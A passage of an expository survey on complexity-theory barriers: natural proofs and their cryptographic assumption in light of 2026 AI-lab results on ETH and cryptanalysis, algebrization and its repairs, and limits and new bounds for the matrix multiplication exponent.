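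The argument contradicts the security of the pseudorandom function only if the function is secure against attacks of N^O(1) steps, which is exponential in n, so the key must be long enough to resist them. Suppose that breaking a key of m bits takes 2^√m steps. A key of n^2 bits then takes only 2^n = N steps to break, about as long as reading the truth table. A key of n^3 bits takes 2^(n^1.5) steps, which is more than the N^d = 2^(dn) steps of a test once n exceeds d^2, for any constant d. In general, if breaking a key of m bits takes 2^(m^ε) steps, a key of n^c bits is long enough for any c above 1/ε. The circuit in step 2 still has polynomial size, because n^c is a polynomial.

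Unlike the relativization barrier, this one is conditional. If a natural property useful against all polynomial-size circuits existed, for every ε > 0 there would be algorithms that factor n-bit numbers, or compute discrete logarithms, in fewer than 2^(n^ε) steps. The barrier does not restrict proofs that P equals NP.

Avi Wigderson noticed that no natural proof can show that discrete logarithms need circuits of size 2^(n^ε), and this result needs no unproven assumption. Discrete logarithms are about as hard on typical inputs as on the worst ones, so if they need circuits this large, they can be used to construct pseudorandom functions. No natural property is then useful against polynomial-size circuits, so a natural proof of this hardness would rule out the property it relies on.

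Cryptographers have candidates for pseudorandom functions even in TC0, the class of constant-depth circuits with majority gates. Natural proofs therefore probably cannot show that any problem in P lies outside TC0, a class only slightly beyond the circuits for which theorists had proved lower bounds by 1987.

### The assumption after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The barrier holds only if some pseudorandom function with m-bit keys resists all attacks of fewer than 2^(m^ε) steps, for some fixed ε > 0. Several results from late 2026 are relevant to this assumption.

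On October 26, OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic soon published its own. Aaronson (2026) gave the running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), omitting a log log n factor in the exponent. The algorithms can also count the satisfying assignments.

To compare this with 2^(n^ε), write the denominator as a power of n. With logarithms to base 2,

√log n = n^(log log n / (2 log n)),

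and therefore n/√log n = n^(1 − δ), where δ = log log n / (2 log n). As n grows, δ approaches 0, so for any fixed ε below 1 the exponent n/√log n eventually exceeds n^ε. For n = 2^100, the new algorithm divides n by √log n = 10, while an algorithm with exponent n^0.9 would divide it by 2^10 = 1,024. For n = 2^10000 the two divisors are 100 and 2^1000. The extra factor log log n makes the actual saving even smaller. A problem can therefore require 2^(n^ε) steps even though this algorithm exists.

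An attacker could also express the search for an m-bit key as a 3-SAT formula. The formula would need at least m variables, one for each bit of the key, and usually many more. The algorithm's running time bound already exceeds 2^(m^ε) on m variables, so the algorithm does not contradict the assumption.

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It holds that for every ε > 0, no algorithm decides the satisfiability of every formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. Brunner and colleagues prove it equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT, with the number of variables n in place of L, and note that the new algorithms are consistent with it.

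The natural proofs barrier could survive even if the Satisfiability Hypothesis failed, since hardness of 2^(m^0.1) would be enough. The hypothesis also doesn't imply the barrier's assumption, because it concerns the worst formulas, whereas a cryptographic function must be hard to break for typical keys. A 3-SAT algorithm that runs in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, with an exponent smaller than every fixed power of n, would refute the barrier's assumption. Computational Complexity gives the same threshold for subexponential algorithms for all of NP. By its assessment, the OpenAI result is not close to that threshold.

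The new algorithm also has no practical effect on cryptography. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type offer no advantage on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reports that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the proofs that VP differs from VNP.

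### The cryptanalytic results of late 2026

Results on specific cryptosystems could matter more, because the evidence that pseudorandom functions exist consists largely of failed attempts to break such systems. Aaronson found cryptography "extremely conspicuous by its absence" from the results that OpenAI released in October, and heard that the companies had discreetly begun to test their models on it. On November 25 he was "virtually certain" that they held unpublished results. Two days later, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) added that it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived.

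Anthropic released four papers on November 30. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one describes new quantum attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attacks would take many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

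The US National Security Agency then urged organizations to move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes the warning to separate, unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds that encryption has not been "cracked" as far as outsiders can tell. Tangermann (2026) writes in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* that the New York Times reported on December 7 that the weakness concerns elliptic curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic and messaging.

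An attack can make a deployed system unsafe without affecting the barrier. Deployed systems have keys of fixed length, so a moderate speed-up may be enough to break them. The barrier's assumption concerns how an attack's running time grows with key length. The number field sieve, known before 1994, factors m-bit numbers in about 2^(m^(1/3)) steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Razborov and Rudich's argument allows for such attacks by using longer keys. If a new method reduced the exponent to m^(1/10), many systems would need replacing, but the argument would still work with a key of n^11 bits.

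Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor in polynomial time. Quantum attacks like this don't affect the barrier either, because a natural property yields a test that runs on an ordinary computer.

A polynomial-time attack on elliptic curves by an ordinary computer would remove one candidate for a hard problem, but the barrier would need only one other, such as factoring or lattices, to be hard. The unpublished findings may include such an attack, but nothing public as of early December 2026 contradicts hardness of 2^(m^ε) for all the leading candidates. The assumption still looks sound, though the fact that nobody has broken these systems is now weaker evidence for it.

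### Proofs that are not natural

According to Arora and Barak's textbook draft, the theorem discouraged researchers so much that they hardly worked on circuit lower bounds. The stall began years earlier, so the theorem can't have caused it, but this reaction probably prolonged it. The draft calls the reaction extreme and recommends looking for nonconstructive properties. It gives the example of László Lovász, who used a theorem from topology to determine the chromatic number of Kneser graphs, which is the smallest number of colors that gives connected points different colors. No efficient algorithm is known for computing this number in general, but the proof is not very complicated because Kneser graphs are highly symmetrical. Razborov, who was more pessimistic, conjectured that every circuit lower bound provable in certain weak systems of arithmetic must be natural, and existing methods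 use such systems.

Diagonalization avoids the natural proofs barrier because it is not large, meaning that the proof applies to only one function out of 2^N. A program with exponential memory can go through all truth tables of length N in order and select the first one that no small circuit computes, which must exist by Shannon's counting argument. However, this diagonalization relativizes, so researchers must combine it with a step that does not. The proofs that VP differs from VNP end with a diagonalization, which according to Aaronson should let them evade the barrier.

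The best-known combination of this kind is Williams's 2011 lower bound for NEXP against ACC circuits, also written ACC0, which include those that count modulo 6. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Assume that every problem in NEXP has such circuits. By an earlier theorem of Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Wigderson, "yes" answers then have certificates that are exponentially long but whose bits a small circuit can compute one by one.
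2. Take any problem that a guessing program can solve in about 2^n steps. A new program guesses the small circuit instead of the whole certificate.
3. To check the certificate, the new program must verify roughly 2^n simple conditions. It builds an ACC0 circuit that outputs 1 when given the number of a violated condition. The certificate is valid exactly when no input makes this circuit output 1.
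4. Williams found an algorithm that decides whether an ACC0 circuit ever outputs 1 faster than trying all its inputs. The new program therefore takes substantially fewer than 2^n steps.
5. This is a contradiction, because diagonalization shows that some problems solvable by guessing in 2^n steps cannot be solved by guessing in so much less time.

The algorithm in step 4 rewrites the circuit in a simpler form that can be evaluated on all inputs at once, which is impossible for a circuit with oracle gates. Step 5 prevents the argument from applying to random functions. Cryptographers had no candidates for pseudorandom functions in ACC0 as convincing as those in TC0, so a natural proof of the theorem may also have been possible. Arora and Barak had listed the problem in 2007 as an "admittedly not very ambitious" frontier and suggested a nonconstructive property for it. Extending the result to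 general circuits is much harder. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's October results did not include a proof that some NEXP problem needs general circuits of more than polynomial size.

In 2008, Timothy Chow presented properties that satisfy a slightly weaker version of the largeness condition and are still constructive and useful against polynomial-size circuits. They hold for a fraction 2^(−q(n)) of all functions, where q grows slightly faster than any polynomial, like n^(log n), while largeness requires a fraction of at least 2^(−n). Such properties exist under the same cryptographic assumption that Razborov and Rudich used. They don't break any cryptography, because a test based on one would need to examine about 2^(q(n)) random functions to find one it accepts, far more than an attacker with 2^O(n) steps can examine. Chow called proofs based on these properties almost natural. Nobody has proved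 P ≠ NP this way, but his result shows that the barrier depends on the exact definition of largeness.

### Learning algorithms from natural properties

In 2016 Marco Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova showed that a natural property useful against a class of circuits can yield an algorithm for learning functions in that class. The algorithm can query an unknown function f at inputs it chooses, and must produce a circuit that agrees with f on almost all inputs.

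The method uses a generator by Noam Nisan and Wigderson, which uses a function f to stretch a short random seed into a long string. If f is hard, the strings look random. The learner applies the generator to a function f that has small circuits. Each resulting string, read as a truth table, then describes a function with small circuits, so the natural property rejects it. The property accepts many random strings, and therefore distinguishes them from the generator's output. Nisan and Wigderson's security proof contains a procedure that turns any such distinguisher into a circuit that predicts f. Cryptographers use this procedure to show that no distinguisher exists. Here the natural property is one, so the learner runs the procedure to obtain the circuit.

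The method works for classes of circuits powerful enough to carry out the generator's steps. Applying it to the natural property from Razborov and Smolensky's lower bounds gave the first learning algorithm for constant-depth circuits that count modulo a prime. The algorithm runs in time 2^((log n)^O(1)), which is only slightly more than polynomial. A learner this fast for general circuits would break pseudorandom functions, because it could predict their values from a limited number of queries.

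## Algebrization and the limits of algebraic proofs

Arithmetization gets past the relativization barrier, and diagonalization gets past the natural proofs barrier. From the late 1990s, theorists combined the two techniques to prove circuit lower bounds that neither barrier covers, but P versus NP remained as far from a solution as before. Aaronson and Wigderson asked in *Algebrization* (January 2008) whether the same combination could prove P ≠ NP. They found a third barrier, which covers both relativizing arguments and the known uses of arithmetization.

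### Lower bounds that avoid both earlier barriers

PP is the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time program answers correctly with probability greater than 1/2, even if only slightly. It contains NP. N. V. Vinodchandran proved that for every fixed k, some problem in PP has no circuits of size n^k. Aaronson showed that this theorem does not relativize by constructing an oracle relative to which every problem in PP has linear-size circuits.

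The proof also involves the class MA, which is like NP except that the program checking the certificate may use randomness. It runs as follows:

1. If some problem in PP has no polynomial-size circuits, the theorem is true. So assume that they all do.
2. Small circuits can then count the satisfying assignments of a formula. The prover in the sum-check protocol only has to count, so a verifier can accept such a circuit as a certificate and question it in place of the prover. Every problem that reduces to counting is therefore in MA.
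3. These problems include all questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y ...", by a theorem of Seinosuke Toda. Ravi Kannan had shown by diagonalization that some of these questions have no circuits of size n^k.
4. MA is contained in PP, so PP contains such a problem too.

Step 2 fails with some oracles, and the diagonalization in step 3 singles out particular functions, so the proof is not natural.

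Harry Buhrman, Fortnow and Thomas Thierauf had used similar ideas in 1998 to show that MA_EXP, the exponential-time version of MA, contains a problem that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve. Nobody could prove the same for NEXP, although standard hardness assumptions imply that MA and NP are equal.

### Low-degree extensions

A low-degree extension of a Boolean function is a polynomial that agrees with the function on inputs 0 and 1 and whose degree in each variable is at most some small constant. For example, OR on two bits extends to x + y − xy, which at (2, 3) equals 2 + 3 − 6 = −1.

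The formula used earlier for an oracle gate gives the same value from the truth table of OR. At (2, 3), the table entries for 00, 01, 10 and 11 have the weights 2, −3, −4 and 6, so the sum for OR is 0 − 3 − 4 + 6 = −1. None of the weights is zero, so the result depends on all four entries, whereas a query to the function itself reveals only one.

The polynomial x + y − xy is the only multilinear extension of OR, meaning that no variable has an exponent above 1. Allowing squares gives other extensions, such as x² + y − xy. It agrees with OR on inputs 0 and 1, where x² = x, but at (2, 3) it equals 1, while x + y − xy equals −1.

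Ali Juma, Kabanets, Charles Rackoff and Amir Shpilka observed that the value of an n-input Boolean function's multilinear extension at (1/2, ..., 1/2), multiplied by 2^n, is the number of inputs on which the function is 1. For two-input OR, the multilinear extension x + y − xy gives 4 · (1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4) = 3, which is correct. The same calculation with x² + y − xy, which also extends OR but is not multilinear, gives 2.

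### When a result algebrizes

For an oracle A, let Ã be an oracle that evaluates a low-degree extension of A over any finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. Aaronson and Wigderson use two definitions:

- An inclusion C ⊆ D algebrizes if C^A ⊆ D^Ã for every A and every extension Ã.
- A separation C ⊄ D algebrizes if C^Ã ⊄ D^A for every A and every extension Ã.

In both cases, the class that has to be powerful enough for the statement to hold gets the extension. A program can always query Ã only on inputs made of 0s and 1s, so Ã is at least as useful as A, and every relativizing result also algebrizes.

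If both classes had access to the extension Ã, Aaronson and Wigderson could not have shown that IP = PSPACE algebrizes. A program with polynomial memory could query Ã in ways that ignore its structure as a polynomial, and they did not know how a verifier could check such a computation. Whether one or both classes have access makes no difference for P versus NP, because Aaronson and Wigderson's oracles work in either case.

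The last step of sum-check fails with an ordinary oracle but works with Ã, because the verifier can get the value of an oracle gate at a point such as (3, 5) in one query. The rest of the protocol stays the same, so PSPACE^A ⊆ IP^Ã, as long as the PSPACE machines make only queries of polynomial length. The lower bounds for PP and MA_EXP also algebrize, because interactive proofs are their only non-relativizing ingredient.

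### Two test worlds for P versus NP

To rule out algebrizing proofs of P ≠ NP, Aaronson and Wigderson take a PSPACE-complete problem as A and its multilinear extension as Ã. The extension at any point is a sum of 2^n terms, and a program can add them one at a time while reusing the same memory. Queries to Ã therefore add nothing to PSPACE, and

NP^Ã ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ P^A.

An algebrizing proof of P ≠ NP would imply that NP^Ã is not contained in P^A, which is false here.

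Ruling out algebrizing proofs of P = NP takes more work, because it requires an A and an Ã for which NP^A is not contained in P^Ã. As in the construction by Baker and colleagues, the problem is to decide whether A contains a string of length n. The separation now depends on the problem's algebraic query complexity, which is the number of queries a program must make to the extension.

Suppose a program has made t queries and received the answer 0 each time. A may be empty, since the zero polynomial gives exactly these answers. It may also contain a string, for the following reason:

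1. Look for a multilinear polynomial m that is 0 at all t queried points. Its values on the 2^n strings of 0s and 1s are the unknowns, and each query imposes one linear equation on them. By linear algebra there is a solution in which at least 2^n − t of the values are 1.
2. Pick a string w on which m is 1. Multiply m by the multilinear polynomial that is 1 on w and 0 on every other string.
3. The product is still 0 at all queried points. It is 1 on w and 0 on all other strings, so it extends an oracle that contains only w.

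For example, let n = 2 and let the program query (2, 3). The polynomial

m = x + y − xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)/2

is 0 at (2, 3) and 1 on three of the four strings. Multiplied by xy, it is still 0 at (2, 3), and on strings of 0s and 1s it is 1 only on 11. The program cannot tell whether the oracle contains 11 or nothing.

With strings of length 20, a program that has made 8,000 queries still has at least 1,040,576 strings left to rule out. To be certain, it needs 2^20 queries, as many as with an ordinary oracle. Aaronson and Wigderson then build A and Ã in stages, so that every polynomial-time program gives a wrong answer on some input.

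The argument depends on the fact that the product in step 3 can contain squares. With a multilinear extension over a suitable field, a program could find out whether A contains a string of length n by a single query at (1/2, ..., 1/2).

### Lower bounds from conversations

Aaronson and Wigderson also showed how to prove such bounds for multilinear extensions using communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to answer a question about data split between them. Suppose Alice knows which strings starting with 0 are in A, and Bob knows which strings starting with 1 are. To evaluate the multilinear extension at a point, each adds up the terms for their half of the table, and they exchange the results. For OR at (2, 3), Alice's part is −3 and Bob's is −4 + 6 = 2, which add up to −1.

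Alice and Bob can therefore simulate any program that queries the extension. If the program makes T queries over a field with q elements, they exchange about T · n · log q bits. A problem that requires them to exchange many bits must therefore also require many queries.

One such question is whether A contains both 0x and 1x for some string x. This is in NP^A, since x is a certificate. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger had proved that even with randomness, Alice and Bob must exchange a number of bits proportional to the size of their tables, 2^(n−1). A randomized program therefore needs exponentially many queries, and a similar theorem by Razborov rules out fast quantum programs. Any proof that randomized or quantum computers can solve all NP problems in polynomial time would have to use a non-algebrizing step.

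The method applies to many other pairs of classes. *On the Power of Statistical Zero Knowledge* (2016) uses it to show that arithmetization alone cannot prove that PP contains NISZK, a class defined by a type of zero-knowledge proof in which the prover sends a single message. Such a proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### How closely the barrier matches the stall

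Aaronson and Wigderson also constructed oracles relative to which every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size circuits and every problem in NP has linear-size ones. Proving otherwise would require non-algebrizing techniques, whereas algebrizing techniques were enough to prove a lower bound for MA_EXP. The barrier begins almost exactly where progress had stopped, so it explains the stall better than relativization alone, which would also have ruled out the lower bounds for PP and MA_EXP that theorists went on to prove.

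Aaronson and Wigderson argue that arithmetization makes too little use of the formula it starts from. An arithmetizing proof turns a small formula into a polynomial, but then uses only the fact that the polynomial has low degree and is easy to evaluate. The polynomials in their oracle worlds need not come from small formulas.

Queries reveal much more about a small formula. Suppose a 3-SAT formula takes 1,000 bits to write down, so there are at most 2^1000 candidates. Each query to its polynomial at a random point of a large field almost certainly eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates that have a different polynomial. After about 1,000 queries, only formulas with the same polynomial remain, and these are either all satisfiable or all unsatisfiable. The answers therefore contain enough information to determine whether the formula is satisfiable, though nobody knows how to extract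 that information in polynomial time.

Aaronson and Wigderson also tried replacing ordinary numbers with matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. The barrier still holds for matrices of polynomial size.

Some theorems go beyond algebrization. Kolokolova mentions the PCP theorem, by which every problem in NP has proofs that a randomized verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits. Andrew Drucker found an oracle and an extension for which the theorem fails. Williams's lower bound for ACC0 circuits also uses more of a circuit's structure than a low-degree polynomial retains.

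### Steps that do not combine

Combining two algebrizing results does not always give a third. Suppose someone proves, by algebrizing arguments, that a class C is contained in NEXP and that some problem in C has no polynomial-size circuits. Then NEXP contains such a problem. With oracles, however, the inclusion becomes C^A ⊆ NEXP^Ã, while the lower bound is for C^Ã, a possibly larger class, so the lower bound need not carry over to NEXP^Ã. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (Chen, Hu and Ren, 2025) uses this example to show that a proof for NEXP built entirely from algebrizing parts might still be possible, even though the conclusion does not algebrize.

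Aaronson and Wigderson were aware of a similar problem with chains of inclusions. If C ⊆ D and D ⊆ E both algebrize, their definition guarantees only that C^A is contained in E with access to an extension of an extension of A. They could solve this problem for proofs of P ≠ NP, because extending a PSPACE-complete oracle any fixed number of times still gives an oracle that PSPACE can compute, so the first test world still works. They did not know whether two extensions might be enough to prove the lower bound for NEXP.

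The definition is also limited to inclusions and separations, and it never specifies what an algebrizing proof is, as Aydinlioglu and Bach (2016) point out in *Affine Relativization*. Which proof techniques count as algebrizing was therefore left partly to intuition.

### Two repairs

In *An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization* (2009), Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova replaced the definition of algebrization with an axiom called Arithmetic Checkability. The axiom states that every problem in NP has a low-degree polynomial f, computable in polynomial time, such that the answer on input x is "yes" exactly when f(x, y) ≠ 0 for some string y of 0s and 1s.

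Kolokolova gives such a polynomial for finding a group of people none of whom are friends. A small change adapts it to the clique problem. Let x_ij be 1 if persons i and j are friends, and let y_i be 1 if person i belongs to the proposed clique. Multiply together

- the factor y_i + y_j − x_ij − 2 for every pair of people, which is 0 exactly when both are in the group but are not friends, and
- the factor (y_1 + ... + y_n) − t for every t from 0 to k − 1, one of which is 0 exactly when the group has fewer than k members.

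The product is nonzero exactly when y describes a clique of at least k people.

The axiom is true in the real world but false relative to some oracles. Impagliazzo and colleagues define the family of techniques as everything that follows from this axiom and relativizing arguments. Anything provable from two results in the family is also in the family, so combining steps is no longer a problem. The test worlds are oracles for which the axiom holds, such as Fortnow's oracles that include their own polynomial extensions.

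"An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization" showed that IP = PSPACE and the lower bound for MA_EXP follow from its arithmetic checkability axiom, while P versus NP is independent of it. Some combined statements are also independent of the axiom, such as the claim that P differs from NP but randomness adds no power to polynomial-time programs.

The known algebraic theorem that NEXP equals MIP, the multi-prover version of IP, is also independent of the axiom. Aaronson and Wigderson had shown that a version of this theorem algebrizes, but they limited NEXP programs to oracle queries of polynomial length. Kolokolova objects that this limit makes NEXP far too weak, because with one particular oracle it equals P.

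Aydinlioglu and Bach instead used affine relativization, which gives both classes the same extended oracle. In their system, every result that Aaronson and Wigderson classified as algebrizing has an affinely relativizing proof, and none of the statements they had shown to be non-algebrizing has one, apart from those about quantum computation, which the system does not cover. This includes the lower bound for NEXP, which the axiomatic approach had not recovered. Combining algebrizing steps therefore does not get around the barrier under this reading of "algebraic proof", and these techniques cannot settle P versus NP under any of the three definitions.

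### Missing strings and new barriers

Chen and colleagues derived new algebrization barriers from Missing-String, the problem of finding a string of length N that is not on a given list of m strings of length N.

Finding a missing string is linked to circuits because an oracle can store the list. If a function's truth table is the 17th string, a small circuit with the number 17 built in can look up any of its bits. A program that computes a hard function must therefore produce a truth table that is not on the list. If finding a missing string takes too many queries, the oracle can be chosen so that every function the program computes has small circuits. Nikhil Vyas and Williams had used this link in 2023 to study relativization.

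For algebrization, Chen and colleagues needed a version of the puzzle that remains hard when Alice and Bob each hold half of the data. The original is too easy in that setting because they can find a missing string by binary search. Suppose Alice has 000 and 011, and Bob has 001 and 110. They count how many of their strings lie in the first half of the alphabetical order, from 000 to 011. There are only three, so one of the four possible strings is missing. Two of the three are in the range from 000 to 001, which may be full, but the range from 010 to 011 contains only one. One more count shows that 010 is missing. This method works for lists of any length and takes very few messages.

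In their harder version, XOR-Missing-String, Alice and Bob must name a string that differs from the XOR of any of her strings with any of his. The XOR of two strings has a 1 wherever they differ. A circuit can still look up both strings and XOR them bit by bit, so the link to circuits remains.

A random guess is nearly always correct. With 40-bit strings and 1,000 entries in each list, at most a million of about 10^12 strings are forbidden. But a program that computes a function must produce the same truth table each time it runs. Chen and colleagues proved that a randomized protocol that usually gives the same correct answer must exchange at least on the order of m/N bits. They extended the argument to proofs like the one for PP, in which a second candidate for a hard problem is guaranteed to work if the first fails.

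BPE is the class of problems that randomized programs solve in 2^O(n) steps with a small probability of error. Chen and colleagues constructed an oracle A such that every problem in BPE has linear-size circuits that query A, even when the BPE programs can query the multilinear extension of A. Aaronson and Wigderson had a similar result only for extensions in which variables can be squared. The multilinear result also rules out affinely relativizing proofs that BPE needs large circuits.

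Buhrman, Fortnow and Thierauf proved that circuits must be large for infinitely many input lengths, but perhaps not for all. For a slightly broader class of problems, including those where only some inputs count, Chen and colleagues show that extending this bound to all sufficiently large lengths requires non-algebrizing techniques.

That lower bound is also limited in size, because it applies only to functions h that grow more slowly than a half-exponential function, meaning a function f for which f(f(n)) is about 2^n. Chen and colleagues show that algebrizing techniques cannot go beyond this limit for a subclass that includes the hard problem in the original proof. It is not known whether these techniques could go beyond it for the whole class.

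Aaronson and Wigderson had also named problems that algebrizing techniques might still solve. One was to show that for every k, some problem in MA has no circuits of size n^k. Santhanam had come close in 2007 with a proof for a version of MA in which only some inputs need a correct answer. According to Chen and colleagues, by November 2025 nobody had made any progress on removing this restriction or found an algebrization barrier that would explain why.

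## The limits proved for fast matrix multiplication methods

Nobody can tell how far away a proof is for P versus NP, so it is hard to measure how closely the barriers around the problem match the lack of progress. Matrix multiplication allows a more precise comparison because both the records and the barriers are numbers.

The product of two n × n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, has n² entries. The school method uses n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in total. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the smallest number such that for every ε > 0 some algorithm needs at most a constant times n^(ω+ε) arithmetic operations. It is at least 2, because an algorithm must output n² entries, and many researchers conjectured that ω = 2.

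In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the method also works on the blocks of a larger matrix. Each doubling of n then multiplies the work by 7, which gives ω ≤ log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807. Zadeh (2026), in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization*, lists the later records, including these:

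| Year | Authors | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 |
| 2025 | Alman and others | 2.371339 |

In August 2026, the record upper bound on the exponent was 2.371177, only 0.0043 below the bound from 1990. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) obtained it in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* by optimizing about 7 million parameters, partly with an AI system from Google DeepMind. They note that every improvement of the past 40 years used the laser method, which Strassen introduced in 1986.

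### How the laser method works

A tensor, in this context, is a sum of products that each contain an x, a y and a z variable. The x and y variables are inputs, and the z variable marks an output. For example, x₁y₀z₁ means "multiply x₁ by y₀ and add the result to output 1". Strassen's method used tensors like this one:

x₀y₁z₁ + x₀y₂z₂ + x₀y₃z₃ + x₁y₀z₁ + x₂y₀z₂ + x₃y₀z₃.

It has six products, but four multiplications are enough to approximate it. For a small number ε, compute

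(x₀ + εx₁)(y₀ + εy₁)z₁ + (x₀ + εx₂)(y₀ + εy₂)z₂ + (x₀ + εx₃)(y₀ + εy₃)z₃ − x₀y₀(z₁ + z₂ + z₃).

This equals ε times the tensor, plus terms in ε². Dividing by ε gives the tensor with an arbitrarily small error. The border rank of a tensor is the number of multiplications such an approximation needs, and allowing these errors does not change ω.

The tensor has two pieces. One multiplies the number x₀ by the row (y₁, y₂, y₃), and the other multiplies the column (x₁, x₂, x₃) by the number y₀. Each is a small matrix product with a volume of 3, where volume is the number of multiplications the schoolbook method uses.

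Schönhage proved in 1981 that if r multiplications compute several matrix products with no variables in common, and their volumes are V₁, V₂ and so on, then

V₁^(ω/3) + V₂^(ω/3) + ... ≤ r.

He found a way to approximate two independent products of volumes 16 and 9 with only 17 multiplications. Since 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17, this gives ω < 2.55. The inequality does not apply directly to Strassen's tensor, because its two pieces share the outputs z₁, z₂ and z₃. The laser method works around this as follows:

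1. Choose a starting tensor with low border rank that is a sum of small matrix products.
2. Take its N-th power, which combines one product from each of N copies. If the tensor has border rank r and k pieces, the power needs at most r^N multiplications and has k^N pieces.
3. Set some of the variables to zero, so that the remaining pieces have no variables in common.
4. Apply Schönhage's inequality to these pieces and let N grow.

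The Coppersmith–Winograd tensor has an adjustable size q and adds a third kind of piece, x₁y₁z₀ + ... + x_q y_q z₀, and three single products. Its border rank is only q + 2, so for q = 5 seven multiplications approximate 18 products. With q = 6 the method gives an upper bound of 2.3872 on the exponent. Coppersmith and Winograd lowered this to 2.3755 by squaring the tensor before applying the method and merging the square's 36 pieces into 15 larger ones.

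### What the barriers ruled out

The third power brought no improvement, and the 1990 record stood until 2010, when Andrew Stothers analyzed the fourth power with a computer. Others went on to the 8th, 16th and 32nd powers. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, proved a limit on what such powers can achieve. They defined a broader version of the laser method, which can merge pieces in more ways, and showed that using it on one power covers the ordinary method on all higher powers. A limit on the broader version is therefore also a limit on everything the ordinary method can do from that power on. For q = 5, the value behind the records of that time, they found:

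| Power of the tensor | Bound from the ordinary method | Limit for the broader version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3935 | 2.3078 |
| 2 | 2.3756 | 2.3349 |
| 4 | 2.3730 | 2.3659 |
| 8 | 2.3729 | 2.3723 |
| 16 | 2.3729 | 2.3725 |

So the ordinary method cannot reach 2.3725 with any of these powers, and the broader version cannot get below 2.3078. The broader version's limit depends on q and is 2.3234 for q = 6 and 2.2387 for q = 1, although the ordinary method does far worse with q = 1.

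In 2023, Duan, Wu and Zhou got past the narrower limit of 2.3725 with a record of 2.371866, by keeping combinations of pieces that the earlier analysis lost. No later record based on this tensor came close to the broader limit of 2.3078.

A much wider barrier followed in 2018. Alman (2018), in *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication*, considered every way of turning powers of one fixed tensor into matrix products, including approximations like the one above. Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam independently proved some of the same limits. Their argument compares what a tensor costs with what it can give back. For q = 5:

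1. N copies of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor cost about 7^N multiplications.
2. In the other direction, N copies can be used to carry out at most about 5.776^N independent multiplications.
3. An n × n matrix product can be used to carry out about n² independent multiplications. If N copies of the tensor yield such a product, then n² is at most about 5.776^N.
4. The resulting bound on ω is log(7^N) / log n, which is at least 2 log 7 / log 5.776 ≈ 2.219.

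The limit for the whole family of Coppersmith–Winograd tensors is 2.16805. Alman also proved that if the laser method applies to a tensor but does not give ω = 2, then no method of this wider kind can get ω = 2 from that tensor. Given this theorem, the 1990 result was already enough to show that these methods could not prove ω = 2 with the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor.

All these limits concern a fixed starting tensor. *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication* (2018) notes that the limit for tensors built from groups depends on the group. A sequence of larger and larger groups might therefore still lead to an exponent of 2.

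### The route to 2.25

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that ω ≤ 9/4 = 2.25. Zadeh's paper, dated the same day, lowers the laser-method record by 0.000018, to 2.37115924.

OpenAI's proof handles pieces that share variables in a new way, which *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains step by step. Suppose h pieces of volume V share one set of variables but use it in different ways. The proof combines them with a polynomial multiplication and gives each term a factor ε^((i−ℓ)²), where ℓ is the index of the piece and i is the index of a coefficient. As ε goes to 0, only the terms with i = ℓ remain, so each piece gets its own copy of the shared variables. Fewer than two copies of the whole collection then yield, on average, one matrix product of volume hV.

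For pieces that share one set of variables, Schönhage's inequality therefore has a weaker counterpart, in which the volumes are added first:

(V₁ + V₂ + ...)^(ω/3) ≤ r.

In Strassen's tensor, two pieces of volume 3 take four multiplications, so 6^(ω/3) ≤ 4 and ω < 2.3212. This bound is lower than every laser-method record, and it uses a kind of tensor known since 1986.

To get down to 2.25, OpenAI started from polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a polynomial f with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes only a + b − 1 multiplications instead of ab: evaluate both at a + b − 1 points, multiply the values, and recover the result from them. The proof uses three further facts:

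- If b = 1, the second polynomial is a single number, and the multiplication is a matrix product of volume a.
- Two multiplications of f by polynomials with b coefficients can be traded for one with b + 1 coefficients and one with b − 1.
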